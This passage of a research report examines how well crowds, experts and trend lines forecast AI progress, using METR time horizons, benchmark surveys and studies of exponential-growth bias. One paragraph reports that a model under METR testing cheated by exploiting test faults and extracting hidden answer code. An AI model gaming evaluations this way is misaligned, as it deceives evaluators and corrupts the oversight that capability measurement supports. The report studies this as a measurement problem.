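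The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, 8.4 months before the end of the year. A log-linear trend with a doubling time of d months gives a year-end horizon of 1.5 × 2^(8.4/d) hours. Solving for d gives the doubling time that each group's median implies.

| Forecast | Doubling time (months) | End of 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 1.5 |
| Public | 8.4 | 3.0 |
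| Experts | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Long-run trend since 2019 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Superforecasters | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Trend since April 2025 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Trend since August 2025 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Four-month doubling | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Tenfold growth a year | 3.6 | 7.5 |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly matched the long-run trend, but faster trends were also available by then. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 raised the record at 80% reliability from 20 minutes to 25. METR had published the result for o3, the previous record holder, in April 2025 and the result for GPT-5 in August. Extending the growth from those two dates to April 2026 gives the forecasts of 4.2 and 5.3 hours.

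Those two trends are approximate because METR changed its tasks in between. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. On the new estimates, the 50% horizon had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the long-run trend. A forecaster in April therefore had to decide whether the faster growth would last.

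On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that this was already close to the medians for the end of the year. It was above the public's median. In October, Todd considered his forecast of 6 hours on track.

METR's newest results are from 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

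The panel's question is about the 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and o3's was 4.6 times. Dividing the 50% horizon of 27 hours by those ratios gives an 80% horizon of 4.9 to 5.9 hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a second estimate, comparing METR-style horizons with how well AI does on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The METR-style horizons, extrapolated from models' scores on a broader capability index, were 33 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports real-work horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which implies extrapolated horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours.

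On log error, four-month doubling beats the experts' median if the final figure is above 4.7 hours. All of these estimates are above that, so four-month doubling will probably be more accurate. But the evidence is indirect, and the second method partly assumes the trend it would be used to test. All three groups have already beaten the no-change forecast, because the record has reached 3.1 hours and cannot fall.

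Naam mainly argued that time horizons on METR's tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. A forecaster could therefore predict the time horizon well and still misjudge how useful AI will be at work. This does not affect who wins on the panel's question, which asks specifically about METR's measure.

### A forecast of the 50% horizon

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 respondents in the AI Digest survey for 2025, started a January 2026 forecast from the long-run trend. The record for the 50% horizon was then about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th percentile was 40.

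By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the January forecast of 24 hours much too low. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast than to the March one, although the harder tasks make the comparison uncertain.

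Starting from five hours in mid-January, doubling every seven months gives about 14 hours by 20 November, and tenfold yearly growth gives about 35. The faster trend is closer to the November figure of 27 hours on a log scale. Cotra's adjustment to the long-run trend was in the right direction but too small to match the recent rate, while the March revision exceeded that rate.

### How reliable are the horizons?

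The result for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a single model's estimate can make a forecast look good or bad by chance. METR warned in May that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 80% horizons were well below that limit, so they are a better test of the panel's forecasts.

Cheating by models is another source of error. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the tests or used methods the tasks did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating, so reasonable analysts could have recorded different values for the same model.

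The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

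The panel's forecasts are in hours, so a change in how METR measures horizons would affect their scores. If METR had adopted the correction for failed attempts after April, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would have equalled 4.4 to 5.0 hours on the new scale. Scoring growth relative to the starting value, with both horizons measured the same way, would avoid penalising forecasters for such a change.

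A constant doubling time may also not hold for some task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that starts from the 20-minute record of April 2025 includes some of the easier range, so it could be expected to overestimate later growth. So far, however, growth above 30 minutes has been fast.

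The panel's longer-range forecasts depart much further from every trend. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. From the April record of 1.5 hours, the time horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every four. The experts' forecasts for the rest of 2026 followed the seven-month trend almost exactly, but going from 3.4 hours at the end of that year to eight hours in 2030 would require the horizon to double only once every 29 to 39 months.

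## Why do crowds depart from the trend?

Crowds have underestimated progress on most benchmarks, as well as growth in AI revenue and in training compute after 2022. But they have overestimated growth in paper counts, supercomputer speed, and scores on SQuAD2.0 and SWE-Bench Verified. An explanation that accounts only for underestimates is therefore incomplete.

### Exponential growth bias

People usually guess far too low when they extrapolate constant percentage growth by intuition. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria measured this in 1975, and *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar) summarises the result with a simple model. If a series multiplies by e^b each period, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). An accurate forecaster would have α = 1 and β = 1. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw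 a graph, so they used about a fifth of the growth rate or less.

Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. The correct continuation for 1980 is 22,026. With α = 1, someone with a β of 0.20 would answer 148 × e^(0.20 × 5), or about 400, and someone with a β of 0.04 would answer about 180. A longer series does not help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Extrapolations did improve when Timmers and Wagenaar showed students series that fell by a constant percentage. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly.

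*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports a similar test, run in March 2020 on 227 students, most of them at Swiss universities. The students read that 974 people in a country had an infectious disease, and estimated the number after 30 days. One group saw the growth rate as a daily percentage and the other saw it as a doubling time. The last column of the table is the β that the median answer implies if α = 1.

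| Growth as described | Correct answer | Median answer | Answered too low | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,000 | 15,000 | 90% | 0.39 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,000 | 256,000 | 67% | 0.80 |
| 9% a day | 12,900 | 5,000 | 65% | 0.63 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,100 | 15,000 | 41% | 1.05 |

Students underestimated growth most when it was fast and described as a percentage, and the median student given the slower doubling time did not underestimate it. Knowing about this bias did not prevent it. More than 80% of the students in each group thought most others had answered too low.

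The bias also affects how people see the recent past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%.

If this bias drove AI forecasts, they would be too low by the most when growth is fast and the date is distant, and more accurate for quantities that people describe with doubling times, such as time horizons and training compute. Crowds have often stayed close to a published trend on both. The expert panel's long-range forecasts also fit the pattern. The experts expected a seven-month doubling for 2026 and much slower growth afterwards. Measured against the seven-month doubling, that slower growth is equivalent to a β between 0.18 and 0.24, close to Wagenaar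 and Sagaria's value. But experts who believed that growth would soon slow would give the same answer, and these experts used the full growth rate for the first eight months.

Misperception of exponential growth explains other forecasts poorly. Crowds expected too many papers, and their compute forecasts from early 2021 were slightly too high. On revenue, many respondents multiplied the current figure by two or three, which is exponential reasoning with too small a multiplier. Laboratory conditions also differed greatly from those of AI forecasting. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students 30 seconds per problem and told them not to use formal mathematics, while AI forecasters can use a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet should eliminate arithmetic errors, though *Misperception of Exponential Growth* points out that a calculator cannot correct a misunderstanding of the problem.

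Todd admits to a related mistake with benchmark scores, not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size on a log curve as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who saw the first rise and thought in percentage points would expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%. The logit scale gives nearly the same result as the log curve, since the odds of solving a problem grow 2.0-fold between 2% and 4%, 2.3-fold between 10% and 20%, and only 1.2-fold between 10% and 12%.

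This mistake would make forecasts too low on benchmarks where scores have only started to rise, but it does not explain the largest such miss in the 2025 survey. Respondents who answered the FrontierMath question before o3 knew of a 2% record and gave a median forecast of roughly 11%, so they expected the odds to grow about sixfold in a year, faster than the crowd expected on Cybench. Their forecast was too low because the record jumped to about 24% within weeks.

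### Trend damping and anchoring

People also misjudge trends that are not exponential. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 business students series with different trends, different amounts of random noise and two styles of graph. The students' forecasts differed from those of a simple regression in ways that depended on the trend and the style of graph. Their confidence intervals depended heavily on the trend but too little on the noise.

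The usual error in such experiments is trend damping, where people forecast values below an upward trend line and above a downward one. The traditional explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the latest value and adjust too little for the trend. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested this by showing people 50 past sales figures and asking them to forecast the next eight. In one experiment, all the trends were straight lines. Some of the 243 participants in the analysis saw a set of shallow lines and others saw a set of steep ones. Two slopes appeared in both sets. The table shows some of the average slopes they forecast.

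| True slope | Other lines in the set | Forecast slope, little noise | Forecast slope, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | steeper | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 3.8 | shallower | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| 3.8 | mostly steeper | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 6.2 | shallower | 5.42 | 4.89 |

Participants flattened the steepest line but doubled the slope of the shallowest one when the data were noisy. Anchoring can't explain the doubling, because someone who adjusts too little from the latest value will never forecast a steeper trend than the real one. People seem to shift each forecast towards a typical trend, and to shift it further when the data are noisy.

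Participants took their idea of a typical trend partly from the other lines in the experiment, since they gave higher forecasts for the same slope of 3.8 when it appeared among steep lines than among shallow ones. But people also damped trends in a third experiment, in which each saw only one series. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people bring expectations from outside the laboratory, citing an earlier study in which Israelis damped rising food prices much less than Canadians did, apparently because Israelis had lived through higher inflation. By the same logic, people who have followed AI closely should damp its growth less than others. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts did expect faster progress than superforecasters did, although experts on climate technology also expected more progress in their own field.

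Harvey and Reimers argue that the habit of damping trends is mostly sensible. Growth in populations, tumors and the use of new technologies tends to speed up at first and then slow as resources run short, so a steep trend is often the early part of an S-curve. Damping also improved longer-range statistical forecasts on the 1,001 real series of the first Makridakis competition. It looks like a bias in laboratory experiments because the trends used there never fade.

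The argument for damping is about trends on average, so a forecaster still has to decide whether AI resembles the average. Damping would have improved forecasts of language-processing papers, whose growth slowed, but not forecasts of training compute after 2022, when growth sped up.

In the 2025 survey, respondents seem to have pulled their forecasts towards a typical rate of progress. The next table converts the benchmark forecasts into growth in the odds of solving a problem. The FrontierMath medians are approximate.

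| Benchmark and starting record | Growth in odds the crowd expected | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2% (before o3) | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |
| Cybench, 35% | 3.0-fold | 8.5-fold |
| OSWorld, 24.5% | 4.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| SWE-Bench Verified, 55% | 6.0-fold | 3.5-fold |
| FrontierMath, 24% (after o3) | 3.3-fold | 2.2-fold |

The crowd's expected growth rates differ by a factor of two at most, while the actual rates differ by a factor of 15. The crowd's forecasts were too low for the three fastest-growing rows and too high for the two slowest. Cautiously keeping forecasts close together could produce both kinds of error. These errors don't show that the crowd was biased, because good forecasts of an uncertain quantity should vary less than the outcomes do.

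SQuAD2.0 is a clearer case because its trend was almost flat. Like the laboratory participants who saw the shallowest line, forecasters expected more growth than the data suggested.

The COCO forecasts are harder to explain. A damped trend should slow over time, but the crowd's longer forecast implied faster progress than its shorter one. Anchoring on the current record could explain why the shorter forecast was low, but it should have made the longer one low too. Different people may have answered the two questions.

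### Two plausible trends

Todd attributes forecasting too little progress mainly to uncertainty about which trend would hold. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would continue at the faster rate or return to the earlier one. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd also gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

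A forecast between two possible outcomes can be the best one available even though it is certain to be wrong. Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks today, and the length of the tasks it can complete will double either every seven months or every four, with equal probability. After a year, that length will be either 2^(12/7) = 3.3 hours or 2^(12/4) = 8 hours. The midpoint on a log scale is √(3.3 × 8), or about 5.1 hours.

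| Forecast | If the slow trend holds | If the fast trend holds | Average squared log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 hours | correct | 2.4 times too low | 0.40 |
| 5.1 hours | 1.6 times too high | 1.6 times too low | 0.20 |
| 8 hours | 2.4 times too high | correct | 0.40 |

The middle forecast halves the expected squared error. More generally, if the fast trend has probability p and the two outcomes are D apart on the log scale, the best forecast is a fraction p of the way from the slow outcome to the fast one. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p)D².

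All three forecasts have the same average absolute log error, 0.45, so the middle one scores best only because squaring the errors gives large misses more weight. But in practice, growth will scatter around whichever trend holds. If the scatter is equal and symmetrical, the middle forecast is also the median, which most surveys ask for, and it has the lowest expected absolute error.

Whichever trend holds will probably affect many questions at once. A forecaster who predicts the midpoint between two trends on ten questions that all depend on them will miss all ten in the same direction. The chance that all ten forecasts will be too low is one in two, compared with about one in 1,000 if the questions were independent. A long run of underestimates from a single period of fast progress is therefore weak evidence of bias.

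Training compute fits this explanation best. In late 2022, Metaculus's open crowd expected growth between the two published trends. Actual growth exceeded both, so the forecasts were too low. Similar expectations in early 2021 were slightly too high. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was also between two trends. Starting from five hours, the long-run trend gives about 16 hours by the end of the year, and tenfold yearly growth gives about 45.

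The panel's experts gave a forecast for 2026 that matched the slower, seven-month trend rather than falling between the two trends. Either they gave the faster trend almost no weight, or they thought a slowdown was about as likely as an acceleration. Todd's forecast of 6 hours was close to what four-month doubling would give, which fits Todd's claim to have corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. Todd gave this account after seeing the results, so it is better evidence of how one forecaster reasoned than of why crowds' forecasts were too low.

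### Reasoning about the particular benchmark

Some respondents to the 2025 survey explained their forecasts, and many of them reasoned about the test itself. For Cybench, a hacking test, many thought the tasks were hard and also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, which they thought would suggest dangerous abilities and bring more scrutiny. Epoch AI concluded that they had overestimated this reluctance, since the highest reported score reached 82%.

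Respondents gave reasons to expect fast progress on SWE-Bench Verified. Some thought its coding tasks suited the new reasoning models. Others noted that companies worked specifically to raise their scores on it, and that Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model. Several started from o3's 72% and forecast scores near 90%, arguing that scores tend to rise quickly in the steep part of an S-curve.

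Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and isn't sure why the record stopped at 80.9%. Faulty problems probably don't explain it, because separate analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But in Epoch AI's own tests, all models combined had solved only 87% of the problems. To reach the crowd's forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

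Respondents with high forecasts for OSWorld saw it as an engineering problem that more work would solve, while those with low forecasts thought it required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated because models can do much of the benchmark without using the graphical interface, though probably few people knew this at the time. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores listed for its tasks. Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the limit.

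Applying one growth rate to all three benchmarks tests whether this kind of reasoning helped. Starting from records of 55% on SWE-Bench Verified, 35% on Cybench and 24.5% on OSWorld, the crowd expected the odds to grow 4.4-fold on average (the geometric mean). That rate gives forecasts of 84%, 70% and 59%, which miss by a total of 29 percentage points, compared with 40 for the crowd's own forecasts. This suggests that respondents would have done better by ignoring what they believed about each benchmark. But if SWE-Bench Verified starts from o3's 71.7%, the same method misses by 46 points, which suggests that the benchmark-specific reasoning helped, and three benchmarks are too few to settle the question.

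Epoch AI attributes the high FrontierMath forecasts made after o3 to a slight overreaction. Its own reviewer made a similar error, and also assumed that the benchmark's difficulty levels would show which problems AI could solve, but models can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

The crowd's error may also come from the starting score. Respondents after o3 expected the odds to grow 3.3-fold from the survey's figure of 24%, but the best score Epoch AI later measured for o3 was about 18.7%. The same growth from 18.7% gives 43%, two points above the outcome. These respondents may have judged the rate of progress well but started from a score that was too high for the way Epoch AI would measure the result.

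Outdated starting figures also made some forecasts too low. On Cybench, applying the crowd's predicted threefold growth in the odds to the unreported record of 45% gives 71%, which cuts the error from 20 points to 11. On revenue, applying the crowd's predicted 3.4-fold growth to the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which cuts the error from $14.4 billion to $8.6 billion. Much of the crowd's apparent misjudgment of AI progress may therefore come from wrong beliefs about where AI stood at the time.

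The stated reasons are limited evidence. Only a few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts, and 22 of the 33 explanations for revenue forecasts were too vague to show which revenue measure the respondent meant. People may also choose a number first and find reasons for it afterwards.

### How to tell bias from reasonable caution

Organisers could test directly for exponential growth bias by randomly showing half the forecasters past growth as a yearly percentage and the other half as a doubling time, as Schonger and Sele did with infections. They could also vary the charts. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants underestimated an epidemic most when the chart had a linear scale, while some of their forecasts from logarithmic charts were near the correct value. Forecasters who expect AI growth to fade have the same reason to expect it whatever the format,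 so if the format changed the forecasts, at least part of the error would come from misreading the data.

Full probability distributions would help to test the two-trend explanation, because people who think that two trends are equally likely should give an 80% interval that includes both. In the 2025 survey, 42% of the valid intervals for revenue missed the outcome. The respondents who gave those intervals were not just hedging between their best guess and the growth that occurred, because they had treated that growth as very unlikely. But a single surprising year could have put the outcome outside many reasonable intervals.

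Data covering both fast and slow periods would be the most useful, because caution about an uncertain trend should make forecasts too low in fast periods and too high in slow ones, while a bias against growth should make them too low on average across both. An analyst could estimate a correction from one period, such as moving every forecast 30% closer to the trend, and test it on the next. If the same correction kept improving the forecasts, the crowd would be making a systematic error. No fixed increase would have worked for the training compute forecasts, because it would have improved those from late 2022 but worsened those from early 2021.

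Researchers could classify forecasters' explanations before the outcomes are known, recording whether each person extrapolated a trend, expected a slowdown or relied on a feature of the benchmark, and which starting figure they used. Comparing the groups' errors over several years would show which reasons for departing from the trend improve forecasts.

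## What would it mean if a crowd could not beat a trend line?

A crowd's forecasts might be no more accurate than a trend line for at least four reasons. The forecasters may have copied the trend. They may know things the trend leaves out, but make other errors that cancel the benefit. The available information may contain nothing that would improve on the trend. Or the trend may have done well by luck, or because an analyst chose it after seeing the outcomes.

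### How to tell the explanations apart

If forecasters copy a trend, their forecasts will stay close to it even when it turns out to be wrong. In the expert panel's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' time-horizon forecast almost exactly matched a seven-month doubling time. That doesn't prove they copied the trend, because they may have had other reasons to expect that rate. A survey organiser could test for copying by showing a random half of the forecasters a line fitted to the past two years and the other half a line fitted to the past six. If the two groups' median forecasts differed by about as much as the lines, the forecasters would mostly be copying the line they were shown.

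If forecasters have extra information but also make extra errors, their departures from the trend should be in the right direction more often than chance, but too large or too erratic. The remedy depends on the kind of error. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) explains that simple averaging works well when people share the same information and make random mistakes in using it. When people hold different pieces of information, averaging wastes some of it. A better method uses how far each person has moved from a common starting point, such as the historical frequency of an event.

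Showing that nothing more can be predicted is harder, since someone may always find a better method. The explanation becomes more plausible if experts, statistical models and people with strong incentives all fail to improve on the trend. For AI benchmarks, it could only be true of forecasts based on public information. Before OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath result in December 2024, its staff could have predicted the jump in the record that surprised most forecasters.

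Luck is a serious possibility with so few questions. If a crowd and a trend are equally accurate, the trend will still be closer on at least seven of ten independent questions about 17% of the time. New questions, with the trend rule fixed beforehand, are the best check on both luck and hindsight.

### The encompassing test

Comparing average errors can't show whether a crowd adds information to a trend. An encompassing test can, by fitting a regression to many resolved questions:

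outcome = a + b × crowd forecast + c × trend forecast + error.

If b is zero, the crowd's forecast doesn't help someone who already has the trend, and statisticians say that the trend "encompasses" the crowd. If c is zero and b is not, the crowd encompasses the trend. If both are above zero, a combination should be more accurate than either forecast alone. Zarnowitz mentions a related early test by the economist Jacob Mincer, which separates what a forecast and an extrapolation have in common from what each contributes.

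With few questions, it helps to make the two weights add up to one:

outcome − trend = a + w × (crowd − trend) + error.

Here w is the share of the crowd's departure from the trend that the analyst should keep. The invented example below has six benchmark questions, with all figures in percentage points.

| Question | Trend | Crowd | Outcome | Trend's miss | Crowd's miss | Miss of their average |
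|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 74 | 70 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 48 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 70 | 64 | 74 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| D | 40 | 52 | 43 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| E | 80 | 66 | 71 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 55 | 59 | 49 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | | | | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The trend was closer than the crowd on four of the six questions and had a smaller average miss. But a simple average of the two forecasts missed by 4.3 points, about a quarter less than the trend alone. The crowd departed from the trend in the right direction on questions A, B, D and E, but usually went too far. The regression gives w = 0.40, so when the crowd was 10 points above the trend, the outcome was typically about 4 points above the trend.

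Six questions are too few to be sure of this. The 95% confidence interval for w runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, so the data are consistent with giving the crowd no weight or all of it. If w were really 0.40 and the errors were of similar size, an analyst would need about 20 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing that w isn't zero.

Giving a less accurate forecast some weight in a combination improves on the better forecast alone if the correlation between their errors is lower than the better forecast's typical error divided by the worse one's. For Zarnowitz's forecast set E, which was slightly less accurate than the average-change model on US output, that ratio is 0.92. Giving set E some weight would therefore have improved on the model unless the correlation between their errors was at least 0.92.

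The four percentage benchmarks in the 2025 AI Digest survey show how fragile the test is on real AI data. If we set a to zero and use the published trends for two benchmarks and the borrowed growth rate for the others, w is 0.81, which would mean keeping most of the crowd's departure from the trend. Without FrontierMath, however, w is −0.47, which would mean moving away from the crowd. On the other three benchmarks, the crowd and the trend were within four points of each other, leaving little departure to evaluate. A crowd that copies the trend creates the same difficulty, because the test can only measure the value of disagreements.

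### Politics

The best-known case of experts losing to simple rules comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the project ran for almost 20 years, and that participants usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes to show how likely they thought each was. The outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

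Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than algorithms that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many kinds of evidence and doubted their own theories sometimes beat the extrapolation algorithms, but not by much, and formal statistical models beat everyone.

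These results are for individual experts, and averaging their forecasts would have helped a great deal. Collins notes that among the experts who relied on one big idea, the average forecast was more accurate than 95% of the individuals. Among the more flexible experts, it beat about 70%. So even though a typical expert lost to an algorithm, the experts' combined forecast might not have. Median forecasts also did much better than individual ones in the 2022 existential risk tournament.

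The experts usually gave too much probability to change, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, whereas crowds forecasting AI benchmarks have more often expected too little change. The book's economic questions are the closest parallel to AI. Looking back, Tetlock and colleagues say that experts had trouble beating extrapolation on economic indicators, as well as on changes of leader and policy.

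### Sports and film markets

In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Goel, Reeves and colleagues tested crowds that had much stronger incentives. They compared betting markets with simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games and nearly 20,000 baseball games. They also compared the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, with a model of opening-weekend revenue for 97 films. The table gives typical errors (root mean square), so lower is better.

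| | Crude average | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, points difference | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, probability of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, logarithm of revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Using a few easily available facts, both models achieved most of the market's improvement over the crude average. The football model used only the home team's usual advantage and each team's results in its last 16 games, and achieved two-thirds of the improvement. The film model used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film, and achieved 97%.

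Goel and colleagues also ran something close to an encompassing test in the other direction. When they combined the football market's forecast with information about which teams were playing, the forecast did not improve. The market's forecast evidently reflected that information already, even though its lead over the simple model was only 3%.

These markets are poor guides to AI in some ways. Football leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, which limits what anyone can predict, although the market's lead remained small when Goel and colleagues looked only at lopsided games. Thousands of similar games provide far better data than a benchmark with two years of history. The film model used web searches, which reflect the public's interest in a particular film, so it wasn't a trend line. An equivalent for AI might use the size of planned data centers or the release dates of new models.

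### Exchange rates

Exchange rates offer the strongest case that a series can have nothing to predict beyond a simple extrapolation. *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) compared economic and statistical models with a random walk, which forecasts that the exchange rate will stay where it is. The tests covered the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted basket, at horizons from one to twelve months. The random walk did as well as any of the models.

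Meese and Rogoff's *Was It Real?* (1985) restates the earlier finding that the models failed even when they used the actual later values of their economic inputs, which no real forecaster could have known. Uncertainty about those inputs therefore couldn't explain the failure. The models did somewhat less badly in the later period that this second study added.

Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, argue that the random walk is unbeatable only if accuracy is judged by the size of the error. A model with larger errors could still be useful for another purpose, such as predicting whether a currency will rise or fall.

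In this case, the no-change forecast that was more accurate than the models was itself a price set by a crowd. Traders who expect a currency to rise buy it today, which raises today's price until little predictable change is left. But if everyone expects an AI benchmark score to double next year, this year's score stays the same. Growth in AI scores can therefore remain predictable, so a no-change forecast, which works for currencies, is usually a poor one for AI.

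### Energy costs and chip sales

Energy technologies are a closer match, because their costs often fall by a roughly constant percentage a year. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) generated forecasts from various past dates and compared them with actual costs in 2019. The models extrapolated costs from either time or cumulative production, while the competing forecasts were probability ranges that experts gave in surveys.

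The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost. But both methods' median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. The researchers warned against concluding that models are generally better, because they had only a few related technologies and forecasts of no more than ten years.

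The energy results resemble the 2025 AI revenue forecasts, where both the crowd and extrapolation at familiar growth rates were too low. When both forecasts miss in the same direction, a weighted average of them can't beat the better one.

Chip sales are closer still to AI hardware, and whether experts or statistical models forecast them better depended on a single month of data. Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Human Vs. Machines*, studied quarterly forecasts for 110 categories of semiconductors. Industry experts with access to customer orders and other inside information agreed on their forecasts at meetings each May and November. When the models used data only up to the previous quarter, the best model's mean squared error was 33% higher than the experts'. When the models also used data from the first month of the quarter, the best model's error was 36% lower than the experts'.

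The second comparison may be the fairer one, because the experts met in the middle of the quarter and probably knew the first month's figures. However, choosing the best of nine models after seeing their results favors the models. Exponential smoothing, one of the simplest, forecasts a weighted average of past values. Its mean squared error was 79% higher than the experts' without the extra month of data and 4% lower with it. The experts' inside information was worth about as much as one more month of public data. There were only 11 rounds of expert forecasts, so the 110 categories provide much less evidence than 110 independent tests would.

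### What a crowd can offer despite a tie

Crowds are most useful where there is no trend to extrapolate. CMCC points out that experts are often the only source of forecasts for emerging technologies, because nobody has collected data on them yet. The best forecasters can also assign meaningful probabilities to events that seem unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. In 80,000 Hours' *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock says their probabilities were well calibrated across hundreds of such events.

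A crowd could also estimate how wide a forecast's range should be when a series is too short to show how much it varies, because people can compare the benchmark with others they know. People have a mixed record at this. Experts' ranges for energy costs were generally too narrow. In the 2025 AI survey, respondents' ranges were about wide enough on benchmarks but too narrow on revenue.

People may also notice that a trend is about to break before the data show it. In early 2021, the Metaculus crowd correctly expected training compute to grow much faster than the latest known records suggested. In late 2022, crowds failed to foresee an even larger acceleration. Experts surveyed in 2015 also failed to foresee how fast the cost of onshore wind power would fall, even in their low-cost estimates, to which they gave a 10% probability. Relative to the growth of the industry, the cost began to fall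 two to four times as fast as its long-term trend, according to Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory.

Markets do react quickly to news. Goel and colleagues describe a market on whether Colin Powell would win the 1996 Republican presidential nomination. The price collapsed within minutes of Powell scheduling a press conference, because traders guessed he was about to withdraw. A trend line can't use such a hint. But if the news is a new benchmark record, anyone can add it to the data and recalculate the trend.

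Choosing which trend to extend may be the best use of expert judgment. In late 2022, the choice between two published growth rates for training compute changed the 2025 forecast by a factor of seven. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues used for new energy technologies. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customization they needed, then used the rates at which costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

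Forecasters could try the same for new AI benchmarks. They might rate how easily a computer can check the answers, or how much companies compete on the score, and use the growth rate of older benchmarks with similar features. Researchers would have to test whether these features predict growth. Sievert and colleagues tested their method on technologies whose costs were already known, which is easier than forecasting.

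### Costs and false confidence

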